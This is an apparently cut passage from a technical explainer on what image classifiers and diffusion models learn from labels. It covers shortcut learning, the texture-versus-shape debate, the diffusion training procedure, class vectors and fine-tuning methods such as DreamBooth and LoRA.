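Theorists have reproduced neural collapse in a model that contains no pictures. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) summarises this "unconstrained feature model", which treats every h as a set of free numbers and minimises the loss over those numbers and the final weights together, usually with a penalty on their size. Because the same geometry appears without pictures, it must come from the labels and the loss, and it doesn't show which properties of the pictures the earlier layers of a real network used. A network that recognises dogs by the lawn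 behind them could collapse as neatly as one that recognises them by their muzzles.

### Shortcuts

The lawn would be a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training set but does not define the category. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks result from relying on shortcuts.

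The update rule explains why a shortcut can keep a network from learning the real feature. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 dog photographs were taken on grass, and that the grass alone raises the probability of "dog" to 0.99. The error on each of these photographs is then 0.01, or 9.5 for all 950. If the other 50 have a probability of 0.1, their errors are 0.9 each and add up to 45. These 50 photographs now account for more than four fifths of the total error, and a large network can fit them by memorising incidental details. The 950 photographs on grass also show ears, muzzles and tails, but their errors are now so small that they barely affect the weights.

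Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give this account and checked part of it by measuring gradients during training. For examples where the shortcut worked, the gradient quickly faded. For the rest it started high and faded later. They made this measurement on a classifier of online comments, so for images the evidence is less direct and comes from accuracy. On Waterbirds, a test set that places land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water, a standard classifier was right 88.8% of the time overall but only 32.2% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. On a set of celebrity portraits, a classifier for blond hair dropped from 92.4% overall to 50.5% on its worst group. Blond men are rare in that set, so classifiers typically learn to use gender as a cue. Larger networks did no better on Waterbirds. (A later section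 compares ordinary classifiers with generators on these tests.)

A classifier can rely on an unreliable feature even when a perfect one is available. Li and colleagues built an artificial dataset with one feature that separated two classes completely, another that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. A one-layer classifier put considerable weight on the unreliable feature until it had thousands of training examples.

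#### The fish with fingers

The tench is a large freshwater fish and one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Brendel and Bethge (2019) found in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that their classifiers often recognised a tench by human fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to photograph a tench held up as a trophy, so fingers predict the label very well.

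A BagNet is an image classifier that scores each small square of a picture separately, then averages the scores without regard to where the squares were, so each square's contribution can be calculated exactly. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among the network's top five for 87.6% of pictures, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The most influential squares showed that BagNets identified bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck and book jackets by the text on them, which led to confusion between book jackets and T-shirts.

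An ordinary classifier can combine distant parts of a picture, so it may depend less on fingers. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested an ordinarily trained classifier on tench photographs from Google Images. The classifier recognised all 40 fish held by people, 39 of 40 in nets, and 35 of 40 underwater. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a classifier relied on hands, but the result for nets suggests that it could recognise the fish without them. It seems to do worse on fish photographed underwater, although a difference of five pictures is weak evidence. Fingers probably do raise the score for "tench", but the claim that classifiers recognise the fish only by the hands holding it is too strong.

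#### How common shortcuts are

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found 322 harmful features of this kind in ImageNet, including a jet of water for "fireboat". The search used one classifier, but the same features also misled the best ImageNet classifiers of the time, which suggests that the training pictures are the main cause. Training on ImageNet-21k, a version with about 21,000 categories, made classifiers depend less on such features, but classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained badly affected.

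The training method also affects how much a network relies on the surroundings of the labelled object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and compare them with one another. The researchers removed one square at a time to see whether the important ones lay inside the object. Networks with the same design but different training differed substantially in how much they relied on squares outside it.

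Shortcuts can be hard to diagnose from the misclassified picture alone. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a red patch as a shortcut for "sheep", and the network learned to depend on it. It then classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. A standard heat map, which highlights the areas of a picture that influenced the answer, could not reveal the cause because the patch was missing from that picture. The researchers found the cause by tracing the mistake to an influential training picture and the patch within it.

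### Texture or shape

Fingers and lawns are specific shortcuts. Researchers have also debated whether classifiers generally rely on the wrong kind of feature, using an object's surface texture instead of its shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. The classifiers were four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small grids of weights across a picture. The researchers used software to repaint photographs so that the shape of one object carried the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to the people and the networks, with 16 possible answers. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and one network, ResNet-50, chose it 22.1% of the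 time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The network's design did not force this result. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. The success of BagNets supports the explanation that networks rely on texture because they can classify ordinary training images without learning overall shape.

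Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the "texture" in the repainted pictures often contains pieces of shape, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens its signal. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a classifier may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still not need texture for ordinary pictures.

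They therefore weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures. The CLIP figures are for its image network.

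| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

On this evidence, the basic ResNet-50 depends most on local shape, meaning the shape of small parts such as a beak or a wheel. Better training halves the damage, so this dependence is not fixed by the network's design. It also varies with the subject of the images. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields.

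The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because it removes more shape than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which could cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of problem in general terms. The result shows that a ResNet-50 can work with much less texture than usual, but not that it can work without any.

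Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They object that the original experiment's score is a ratio, so a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture right 2% receives the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Many of the repainted pictures were also hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

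Kim and colleagues' replacement test has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape (such as clocks) and half mainly by texture (such as strawberries). The score depends on how high the network ranks the correct label among all its labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture. But Kim and colleagues chose categories in which either shape or texture already dominates, and they judged the test partly by whether it confirmed what they expected of various training methods. The balanced score may therefore reflect the balance built into the test.

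The original claim no longer holds for convolutional networks in general. A ResNet-50 with basic training does depend heavily on small, local patterns, though whether a patch of feathers counts as "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition. People can also use local patterns, but their accuracy drops far less when those patterns are broken up.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

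Classifiers use some features that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument for this. An adversarial example is a picture with pixel changes that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set entirely from such pictures and labelled each with the wrong answer, so a dog altered to register as a cat was labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on this set still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the category in normal pictures.

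Camera settings and JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files, also leave invisible traces, which Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied in *Invisible Shortcuts*. These traces can correlate with categories. In a web collection derived from LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players.

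The researchers tested whether networks use these correlations by defining 22 compression settings and randomly assigning one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed the whole training set, varying how often a picture got its class's setting rather than a random one. As the link between class and compression became stronger, ResNet-50 encoded the compression settings more clearly and its accuracy on the original test pictures fell. Its accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link, because it had learned to identify the category partly from the file's compression.

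In the real ImageNet, the link between class and compression is far weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.047 for the 1,000-category version and 0.067 for the 21,000-category version. Even so, networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to traces of compression, though small differences in training may have contributed. Stojnić and colleagues greatly reduced this sensitivity by randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and converting some to greyscale during training.

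Like the lawn, the compression traces would stop predicting the label in a different collection of pictures. The patterns in the 2019 experiment are harder to dismiss because they helped predict the labels of new pictures from the same source. They aren't part of any definition of "dog", but the loss doesn't penalize a classifier for using them.

### What a classifier draws

One way to see what raises a class's score is to run the training procedure on the picture instead of the network. The weights stay fixed, and each step changes the pixels in the direction that increases the chosen score:

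new picture = old picture + step size × gradient of the score with respect to the pixels

For a one-layer classifier, this gradient is the class's weight vector, so repeated steps produce the class's template, such as the two-headed horse. For a deep network, the gradient changes with the picture, and the result is harder to predict.

In 2015, Google engineers published pictures made this way, work that became known as DeepDream. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The training photos presumably included few dumbbells without someone lifting them, so the network had learned arms as part of the category. The engineers also had to add a rule that kept neighbouring pixels similar. Without such a rule, the procedure tends to produce images that look almost like static but score very highly, as one would expect if patterns people can't see contribute to the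 score.

Another solution is to train a robust classifier. Each training step searches for a small pixel change that increases the loss on a picture, then updates the weights using the altered picture. This search can reverse invisible patterns, so the classifier has to rely more on features that a small change cannot remove. Changing a picture to raise one of the classifier's scores then tends to produce recognisable parts of objects.

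*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) applies this to photographs, changing each one by a limited amount so that a robust classifier assigns it to a different class. When the target class was "tench", human hands and faces appeared. Watermarks appeared for "granny smith", a type of apple, and the bars of a cage appeared for "white shark". All of these are common in the training pictures for those classes. Divers, for example, often photograph white sharks from inside a cage. The hands are also independent evidence for the tench case, because BagNets and robust classifiers work very differently.

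If a classifier has not had robust training, its score alone is not enough to guide realistic changes to an image. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) adds a diffusion model to keep the changes realistic while the classifier's score steers them. In three classifiers of different designs, adding flowers increased confidence in "bee" without any change to the bee, and adding features of a tiger's face increased confidence in "tiger cat", a category of domestic cat. The diffusion model may influence which flowers appear, but the rise in confidence comes from the classifiers.

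Pictures made by maximising a score are a poor guide to what a typical member of the category looks like. Since a classifier has no model of which pictures are probable, a picture with five overlapping dog faces may score higher for "dog" than any real photograph. The smoothness rule, the starting photograph and the diffusion model each supply some of the missing knowledge about what pictures look like. (A later section returns to these images as a method for studying single units.)

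## How a diffusion model learns what a label looks like

A diffusion model trains on the same pairs of pictures and labels as a classifier, but it takes the label as an input instead of predicting it. Developers add noise to each picture and train the model to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the label. The label affects the model's weights only to the extent that it improves the estimate.

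### One training step

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training procedure that most later image generators adapted. Their main models had no labels, but a label only adds one more input. A step with a label goes as follows:

1. Pick a training picture x and its label y, such as "dog".
2. Pick a noise level σ at random.
3. For every number in the picture, draw a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy picture is x + σε.
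4. Run the denoiser on the noisy picture, the noise level and the label to get an estimate of ε.
5. Square the differences between the estimated and the true ε, add them up, and adjust the weights to lower the total.

The σ notation follows *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). Ho and colleagues also shrink the picture as the noise grows, which keeps the numbers in a convenient range.

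Suppose one pixel has the value 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, σ is 2 and ε is −0.5. The noisy pixel is 0.6 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.4. If the denoiser estimates ε as −0.2, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The implied value of the clean pixel is −0.4 − 2 × (−0.2) = 0, which is 0.6 too low. Estimating the noise and estimating the clean picture are therefore the same task in different units. Ho and colleagues chose to estimate the noise because estimating the clean picture gave worse results in early experiments.

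"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" simplified the loss used in training. The theory behind the model gives more weight to errors at low noise levels, where the denoiser only has to restore fine detail. Dropping these weights improved the FID on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better.

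Most large generators run this procedure on compressed pictures. In Peebles and Xie (2022), *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, a separate network first reduces a 256-by-256-pixel picture from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The denoiser works on the compressed version, and a decoder turns the final result back into pixels.

### Why the best prediction is an average

Many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so the denoiser usually cannot recover the original exactly. Suppose the possible originals are x₁, x₂, …, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … given the noisy picture. The expected squared error of a prediction g is the sum of p × (x − g)². Its slope with respect to g is −2 times the sum of p × (x − g), which is zero when g equals the sum of p × x. The best prediction is therefore the average of the possible originals, weighted by their probabilities. *A solvable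 model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) starts from this result, which holds for any set of pictures.

When the denoiser is given a label, the average covers only originals that fit both the noisy picture and the label. The denoiser therefore learns what the clean version of each noisy picture would look like, on average, if it belonged to the labelled category.

If the input is almost pure noise and the label is "dog", the best prediction is the brownish smear described earlier. Generation works because the model removes the noise gradually, and at each lower noise level fewer originals remain plausible. The next section follows that process. (A denoiser that computed the exact average over its training pictures would end up copying them, and a later section explains why this usually doesn't happen.)

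### A picture with one number

The effect of the label is easiest to calculate when a picture is a single number. Suppose pictures in class A are normally distributed with mean +1 and those in class B with mean −1, each with variance 0.25. The classes are equally common, and the noise level σ is 1.

For a class A picture, the noisy value varies around +1 with a total variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Only a fifth of that variance comes from the picture itself, so the best prediction attributes a fifth of any deviation to the picture and the rest to noise:

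best prediction given A = 1 + 0.2 × (noisy value − 1)

At a noisy value of 0, this gives 0.8. The same reasoning gives −0.8 for class B. Without a label, the best prediction is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each class given the noisy value.

| Noisy value | Prediction given A | Prediction given B | Prediction without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.73 |
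| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.14 |

At a noisy value of 0, the unlabelled prediction is also 0, a value that is rare in both classes. The label "A" moves the prediction by 0.8. At a noisy value of 2, the label "A" moves it by only 0.06, because the noisy value already makes class A very likely.

The label also reduces the error. At a noisy value of 0, the expected squared error is 0.84 without a label and 0.20 with one. Averaged over all noisy values, it drops from about 0.53 to 0.20. The remaining 0.20 comes from variation within each class, which the label doesn't specify.

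Gradient descent produces this use of the label without anyone programming it in. Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.2 × noisy value + b × s, where s is +1 for the label "A" and −1 for "B", and b is a weight that starts at 0. The slope of the expected loss with respect to b is −2 × (0.8 − b). With a learning rate of 0.1, b rises to 0.16 after one average step and 0.288 after two, and eventually settles at 0.8. If the labels were random, the corrections from the two labels would cancel out and b would stay near 0, so the label would have almost no effect on the prediction.

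### Measuring how much the label helps

The reduction in error has an exact connection to probability. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show that for the best possible denoiser:

log p(x|y) − log p(x) = ½ × total over noise levels of (error without label − error with label)

The errors are expected squared errors in the noise estimate, and the total is an integral over noise levels on a logarithmic scale. The left side measures how much more probable the picture x becomes once the label y is known. A denoiser that made the best prediction at every noise level would therefore have learned p(x|y), the distribution of pictures for each label, even though probabilities don't appear in the training loss. Real denoisers only approximate the best prediction, so the equation gives only estimates for them.

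The equation also works for a single word in a caption, by comparing the error with and without that word. In the caption "a kitten drinking milk from a saucer", the word "milk" may reduce the error very little because the other words already suggest it. Kong and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 by changing one word in a photograph's caption and generating an edited picture. In their example where this barely changed the picture, the word also reduced the error very little. A map of the network's attention still highlighted the word, so attention alone does not show that the picture depends on it.

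### Flow matching

Many current generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, train with a closely related objective, flow matching. The training procedure mixes a picture and noise in proportions t and 1 − t, and the network predicts the velocity, which is the picture minus the noise. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) gives the conversion between the two objectives:

clean prediction = mixture + (1 − t) × velocity

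In the one-number example, t = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 1. If the mixture is 0 and the label is "A", the best velocity is 1.6, and the formula gives 0 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, as before. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats flow matching and the older formulations as versions of one principle. In practice, flow matching and the older formulations can still produce different models, because an error in velocity equals the error in the clean prediction divided by 1 − t. Penalizing velocity errors equally at every noise level therefore puts more weight on low noise levels than penalizing errors in the clean picture equally does.

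### From class name to class vector

In the one-number example, the label entered as a single number, s. A real denoiser has a class vector for each category, a list of numbers that start out random and change during training like the model's other weights. Peebles and Xie trained diffusion transformers on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Like the vision transformers in the previous section, these models split their input into small squares called patches. In their largest model, each class vector has 1,152 numbers.

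The model adds the class vector to a timestep embedding, a vector of the same length that encodes the noise level. From the sum, a small network computes a scale and a shift for each unit, which the layer applies as follows:

new activation = scale × (old activation − mean) / standard deviation + shift

This is adaptive layer normalisation. Suppose the standardised activation, the middle part of the formula, is 1.5. If the vector for "dog" produces a scale of 1.2 and a shift of −0.1, the new activation is 1.7. If the vector for "cat" produces 0.5 and 0.3, it is 1.05. The rest of the network then processes different numbers for the two labels, although its weights are the same.

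The class vectors together contain about 1.15 million numbers, while the model has hundreds of millions of weights that all categories share. Most of what the model has learned about fur, eyes and grass must therefore be in the shared weights. The vector for "dog" selects how to use that knowledge and can't produce an image of a dog without those weights.

Peebles and Xie compared four ways of supplying the label and the noise level. In their preferred version of adaptive normalisation, every block of layers starts by passing its input through unchanged, and its effect grows gradually during training. After 400,000 training steps, a model using this method had an FID nearly half that of a model that received the label and noise level as two extra items alongside the patches. Cross-attention, which the next part explains, also did worse and required about 15% more computation. But the label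 and noise level were supplied as only two vectors, so the result does not show which method suits long captions.

Developers still vary the design. *MPDiT* (2026), for example, gives each class several learned vectors, arguing that storing all the information about a class in a single vector may slow training.

During training, developers also replace the label with a blank one for a random share of the pictures. The same network can then make predictions with and without a label, which the guidance method in the next section requires.

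### From caption to picture

A class vector adjusts every patch in the same way, but a caption such as "a dog beside a red ball" has to affect different parts of the picture differently. According to *Generative Models* (2026), a book-length overview, diffusion transformers started with class labels, but versions that work from text now dominate in practice.

A text encoder first turns the caption into a list of vectors, one for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For every patch, a cross-attention layer then computes a score for each token, and softmax turns these scores into proportions, just as it turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. The layer mixes the tokens' information in those proportions and adds the result to the patch. The highest score may be for "dog" in one patch and "ball" in another. The same training procedure sets the weights that produce the scores,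 so the layer learns to add information from "ball" to a patch where doing so reduces the denoising error.

Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint attention, which puts the patches and the caption tokens in one sequence. The patches take information from the tokens as before, but the tokens can also take information from the patches, so the vector for "ball" changes as it passes through the layers.

Developers usually take the text encoder from another project and keep its weights fixed. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder, which learned by matching captions to pictures. Other generators used T5, a language model trained only on text. *Semantic Routing* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use of large language models as encoders. Most designs use the output of a single layer, but in the study, giving different layers of the denoiser different mixtures of the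 language model's layers improved the match between picture and text.

Some models also compress the whole caption into one vector and use it like a class vector. Starodubcev et al. (2026) found in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* that this vector can shift pictures towards chosen properties without retraining.

A fixed encoder limits what a denoiser can learn. If two captions produce identical vectors, the denoiser cannot learn to treat them differently. It can, however, use distinctions that the encoder's original task barely used. Kong and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the CLIP-type model that supplied its text encoder. Each had to pick the caption with the correct relation between two objects. Stable Diffusion was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the CLIP-type model. It did much better on "wearing" (84.1% against 44.9%) but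 worse on "beneath" (50% against 90%). The two models needed different scoring methods, and an older method gave Stable Diffusion only 50.0%, so the size of the gap depends partly on the scoring method.

### Teaching a model a new word

People can add a category to a trained diffusion model with a few pictures, often three to five. Suppose someone has four photographs of a particular dog and wants the made-up word "zib" to refer to it. The three common methods all repeat the usual training step on these photographs, with captions such as "a photo of zib", but differ in which parameters they train.

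Textual inversion keeps every weight in the text encoder and the denoiser fixed, and uses gradient descent to find a vector for the new word that lowers the denoising error on the four photographs. The vector takes up a few kilobytes at most. Because the weights don't change, the method can work only if the model could already generate something close to this dog.

In the one-number example, the trained denoiser predicts 0.2 × noisy value + 0.8 × s. For a new class with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, the best prediction is 0.2 × noisy value + 0.4, which the denoiser produces with its weights fixed when s is 0.5. But if the new class has a variance of 0.04, the best prediction multiplies the noisy value by about 0.04 instead of 0.2. No choice of s changes that multiplier, so the weights have to change.

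DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights. The user pairs a rare word with the name of the broader category, as in "a zib dog", so the model can build on what it has learned about dogs. Because there are so few photographs, training may make every dog the model draws look like the one in them. To counter this, DreamBooth also trains on ordinary dog pictures that the original model generated, with the caption "a dog".

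LoRA (low-rank adaptation) stores such changes in far fewer numbers. It leaves each original grid of weights fixed and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin grids. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 weights has 1,048,576 entries. Two thin grids of 1,024 by 4 and 4 by 1,024 have 8,192 entries in total, less than 1% as many. Users often combine LoRA with DreamBooth's captions and extra pictures, then share the small correction file.

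None of the methods specifies which part of the photographs the word refers to. If all four photographs show the dog on a blue sofa, a vector that encodes both the dog and the sofa lowers the error more than one that encodes only the dog. It helps to use photographs taken in different places, or to mention the sofa in the captions so that the existing word "sofa" can account for it. The same problem occurs with the computer mouse in pictures of keyboards.

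### How different are the class vectors?

In February 2026, Pham, Zhang and colleagues reported in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* that class vectors are nearly parallel, even though they determine which category a model draws. The study examined six diffusion transformers trained on ImageNet: the original DiT of Peebles and Xie and five later designs.

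The researchers measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity between the vectors for different classes ranged from 0.90 for DiT to 0.99 for a design called REPA. Most of the vectors' magnitude was in very few of their 1,152 dimensions. In the later designs, only about 10 to 20 dimensions had values above 0.1. The researchers concluded that a small number of dimensions carry nearly all the information about the category, and that removing up to two thirds of the rest has little effect on quality.

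#### The shared timestep embedding

Each of the compared vectors was the sum of a class vector and the timestep embedding, which is identical for all classes at a given noise level. A large shared part makes vectors look alike even when their class vectors differ. For example, two class vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a shared vector of length 10, at right angles to both, raises the similarity to 100/101, or about 0.99.

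An appendix to the study reports the same measurements without the timestep embedding. The effective dimensions in the table are a standard estimate of the share of dimensions that hold most of a vector's magnitude.

| Model | Similarity with timestep | Similarity without | Effective dimensions with timestep | Effective dimensions without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.90 | 0.78 | 10.5% | 70% |
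| SiT | 0.99 | 0.54 | 2.3% | 37% |
| MDT | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.6% | 37% |
| LightningDiT | 0.98 | 0.72 | 2.1% | 36% |
| MG | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.7% | 44% |
| REPA | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.5% | 42% |

The timestep embedding accounts for much of the similarity and nearly all of the extreme concentration. A vector of random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 64% on the measure of effective dimensions, so most of the class vectors are moderately concentrated. Even without the timestep, the class vectors must have a substantial part in common, because their similarities are still 0.52 to 0.85, while those of random vectors of this length would be close to 0.

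That common part cannot indicate which class to draw. According to the study, the scales and shifts are linear functions of the summed vector, so anything "dog" and "cat" share cancels out when comparing their effects. The similarities also cannot be compared with those from neural collapse, because researchers measure those after subtracting the overall mean.

The timestep does not explain the high similarity in every case. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3 in the study, the similarity between whole-caption vectors stayed above 0.99 even without the timestep. These models also receive the caption's separate tokens through joint attention, so they depend less on the whole-caption vector.

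#### Removing dimensions

The study's other main evidence comes from setting dimensions of the summed vector to zero while REPA generated pictures. The Inception Score in the table is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently and they cover many categories.

| Dimensions removed at every step | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 176 |
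| 448 smallest (39%) | 7.21 | 172 |
| 762 smallest (66%) | 9.22 | 125 |
| 1,110 smallest (96%) | 56.23 | 20 |
| 2 largest | 7.85 | 164 |
| 8 largest | 523.76 | 2 |

Removing 39% of the dimensions has little effect, so the vector contains some redundancy. But removing 66% raised the FID by 29% and cut the Inception Score by 29%, which does not fit the claim about two thirds. These changes suggest that the pictures became harder to recognise as members of their category, so some of the small dimensions evidently carry information about the class. Pham and colleagues also report that removing small dimensions only in the last steps improves quality, but in REPA the FID fell only from 7.169 to 7.160. They calculated each score from 5,000 pictures, five per class, which is too few for such a small difference to mean much.

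Removing the eight largest dimensions destroyed the pictures. Those dimensions probably hold much of the timestep embedding, which gives the denoiser the noise level, and a denoiser with the wrong noise level removes the wrong amount of noise whatever the label is. The result therefore does not show that those dimensions encode the category.

Two of the study's other results support its conclusion better. The variation between classes, which a shared timestep cannot affect, was mostly in 15 to 20 dimensions. The classes also stayed apart on a two-dimensional map of the vectors made using only the large dimensions, but merged on one made using only the small dimensions. However, such maps can distort distances, and DiT's pattern of variation differed from that of the other models.

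A few units inside diffusion transformers produce far larger activations than the rest. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the size of these activations hardly changed across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise level fell. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes the same dependence on noise level in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and DiT. Yet *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports that such units carry content that researchers can transfer from one prompt's picture to another's. Both findings could be right if the noise level sets the overall size of the activations, while their pattern across the image patches depends on what is in the picture.

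A more direct test of the class vectors would keep the timestep embedding unchanged and swap only the 20 or so dimensions that vary most between classes. If the model drew trucks when the "dog" vector was given the "truck" values in those dimensions, but still drew dogs when all the other dimensions were swapped instead, the category would depend on a small part of the vector.

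## When the category is settled during generation, and how guidance strengthens it

To make a picture, the program starts with random numbers and runs the trained denoiser repeatedly, often about 50 times, while lowering the noise level. At each step the denoiser predicts the clean picture, and the program moves the noisy picture part of the way towards that prediction. In the simplest version, the rule for going from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ is:

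new picture = prediction + (σ′ / σ) × (noisy picture − prediction)

In the one-number example, where class A has a mean of +1 and class B a mean of −1, the denoiser predicts 0.8 when given a noisy value of 0 at σ = 1 and the label "A". Halving the noise level moves the value to 0.8 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.4, and the denoiser makes its next prediction from there. The early predictions are blurry averages, but each one sets the direction of only one step.

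### The effect of the label as noise falls

The table shows how much the label "A" changes the prediction for a noisy value of 0.9 at four noise levels.

| Noise level σ | Probability of class A | Prediction given A | Prediction without a label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 81% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.904 | 0.904 | under 0.001 |

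At σ = 10 the noisy value carries almost no information about the class, so the prediction depends on the label. At σ = 0.1 both predictions are about 0.904. The label no longer matters because a value this close to +1 could hardly have come from class B. Switching the label to "B" at that point would lower the prediction only to 0.83.

Real pictures have far more than one number, so researchers have had to measure when a picture's class becomes fixed. (A later section describes work that detects a picture's layout in the network's activations at the very first step.)

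### Adding noise to a photograph and removing it again

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added a chosen amount of noise to ImageNet photographs and used a diffusion model to remove it. The model used no labels, so only traces of the photograph left in the noisy image could keep the class the same.

With a little noise, only local details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At a threshold noise level, the chance that the new picture showed the same class suddenly dropped to near random. Some small features still survived beyond the threshold, in pictures of other things. The leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A sofa's armrests took the shape of a car's headlights.

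To measure this, the researchers took 10,000 photographs, ten from each class, passed the original and new pictures through a separate classifier, and compared its activations layer by layer. The similarity of the final class scores fell sharply about halfway through the model's 1,000 noise steps. In the early layers, which respond to small and simple patterns, similarity declined smoothly, and after the sharp drop it was higher than in any other layer. Classifiers of another design gave the same result.

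Diffusion models are often said to generate coarse structure before fine detail. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) mentions the usual explanation that fine detail makes up less of a photograph's signal than broad patterns do, so noise hides it first. Ho and colleagues had concluded from similar tests on portraits that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues disagree because some small features in their tests survived more noise than the class did. But early layers also respond to patches of colour, so part of the surviving similarity may come from overall colouring.

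Their explanation treats a picture as a tree. The class produces a few large parts, and each part produces smaller parts, down to the finest details. An ideal denoiser infers the class from noisy details by working back up the tree. Below the threshold, it can correct errors by combining details that belong to the same part, and the inference becomes more certain at every level. Above the threshold, errors accumulate until it can only guess the class, even though it can still recover many individual details. The change is more abrupt in deeper trees. A mixture of two simple clusters, such as the one-number example, also has a noise level at which the class becomes unclear, but it has no hierarchy of parts that could survive a change of class.

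A follow-up in the 2025 thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* used 344 starting images with 128 runs each. It found that the class changed at 60% to 70% of the noising process and that changes at that point were correlated across the whole picture. This fits the tree account, in which a new class replaces many parts at once. The gap between 50% and 60–70% probably means little, because these percentages depend on how quickly a model adds noise and on how researchers measure the change.

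### Speciation

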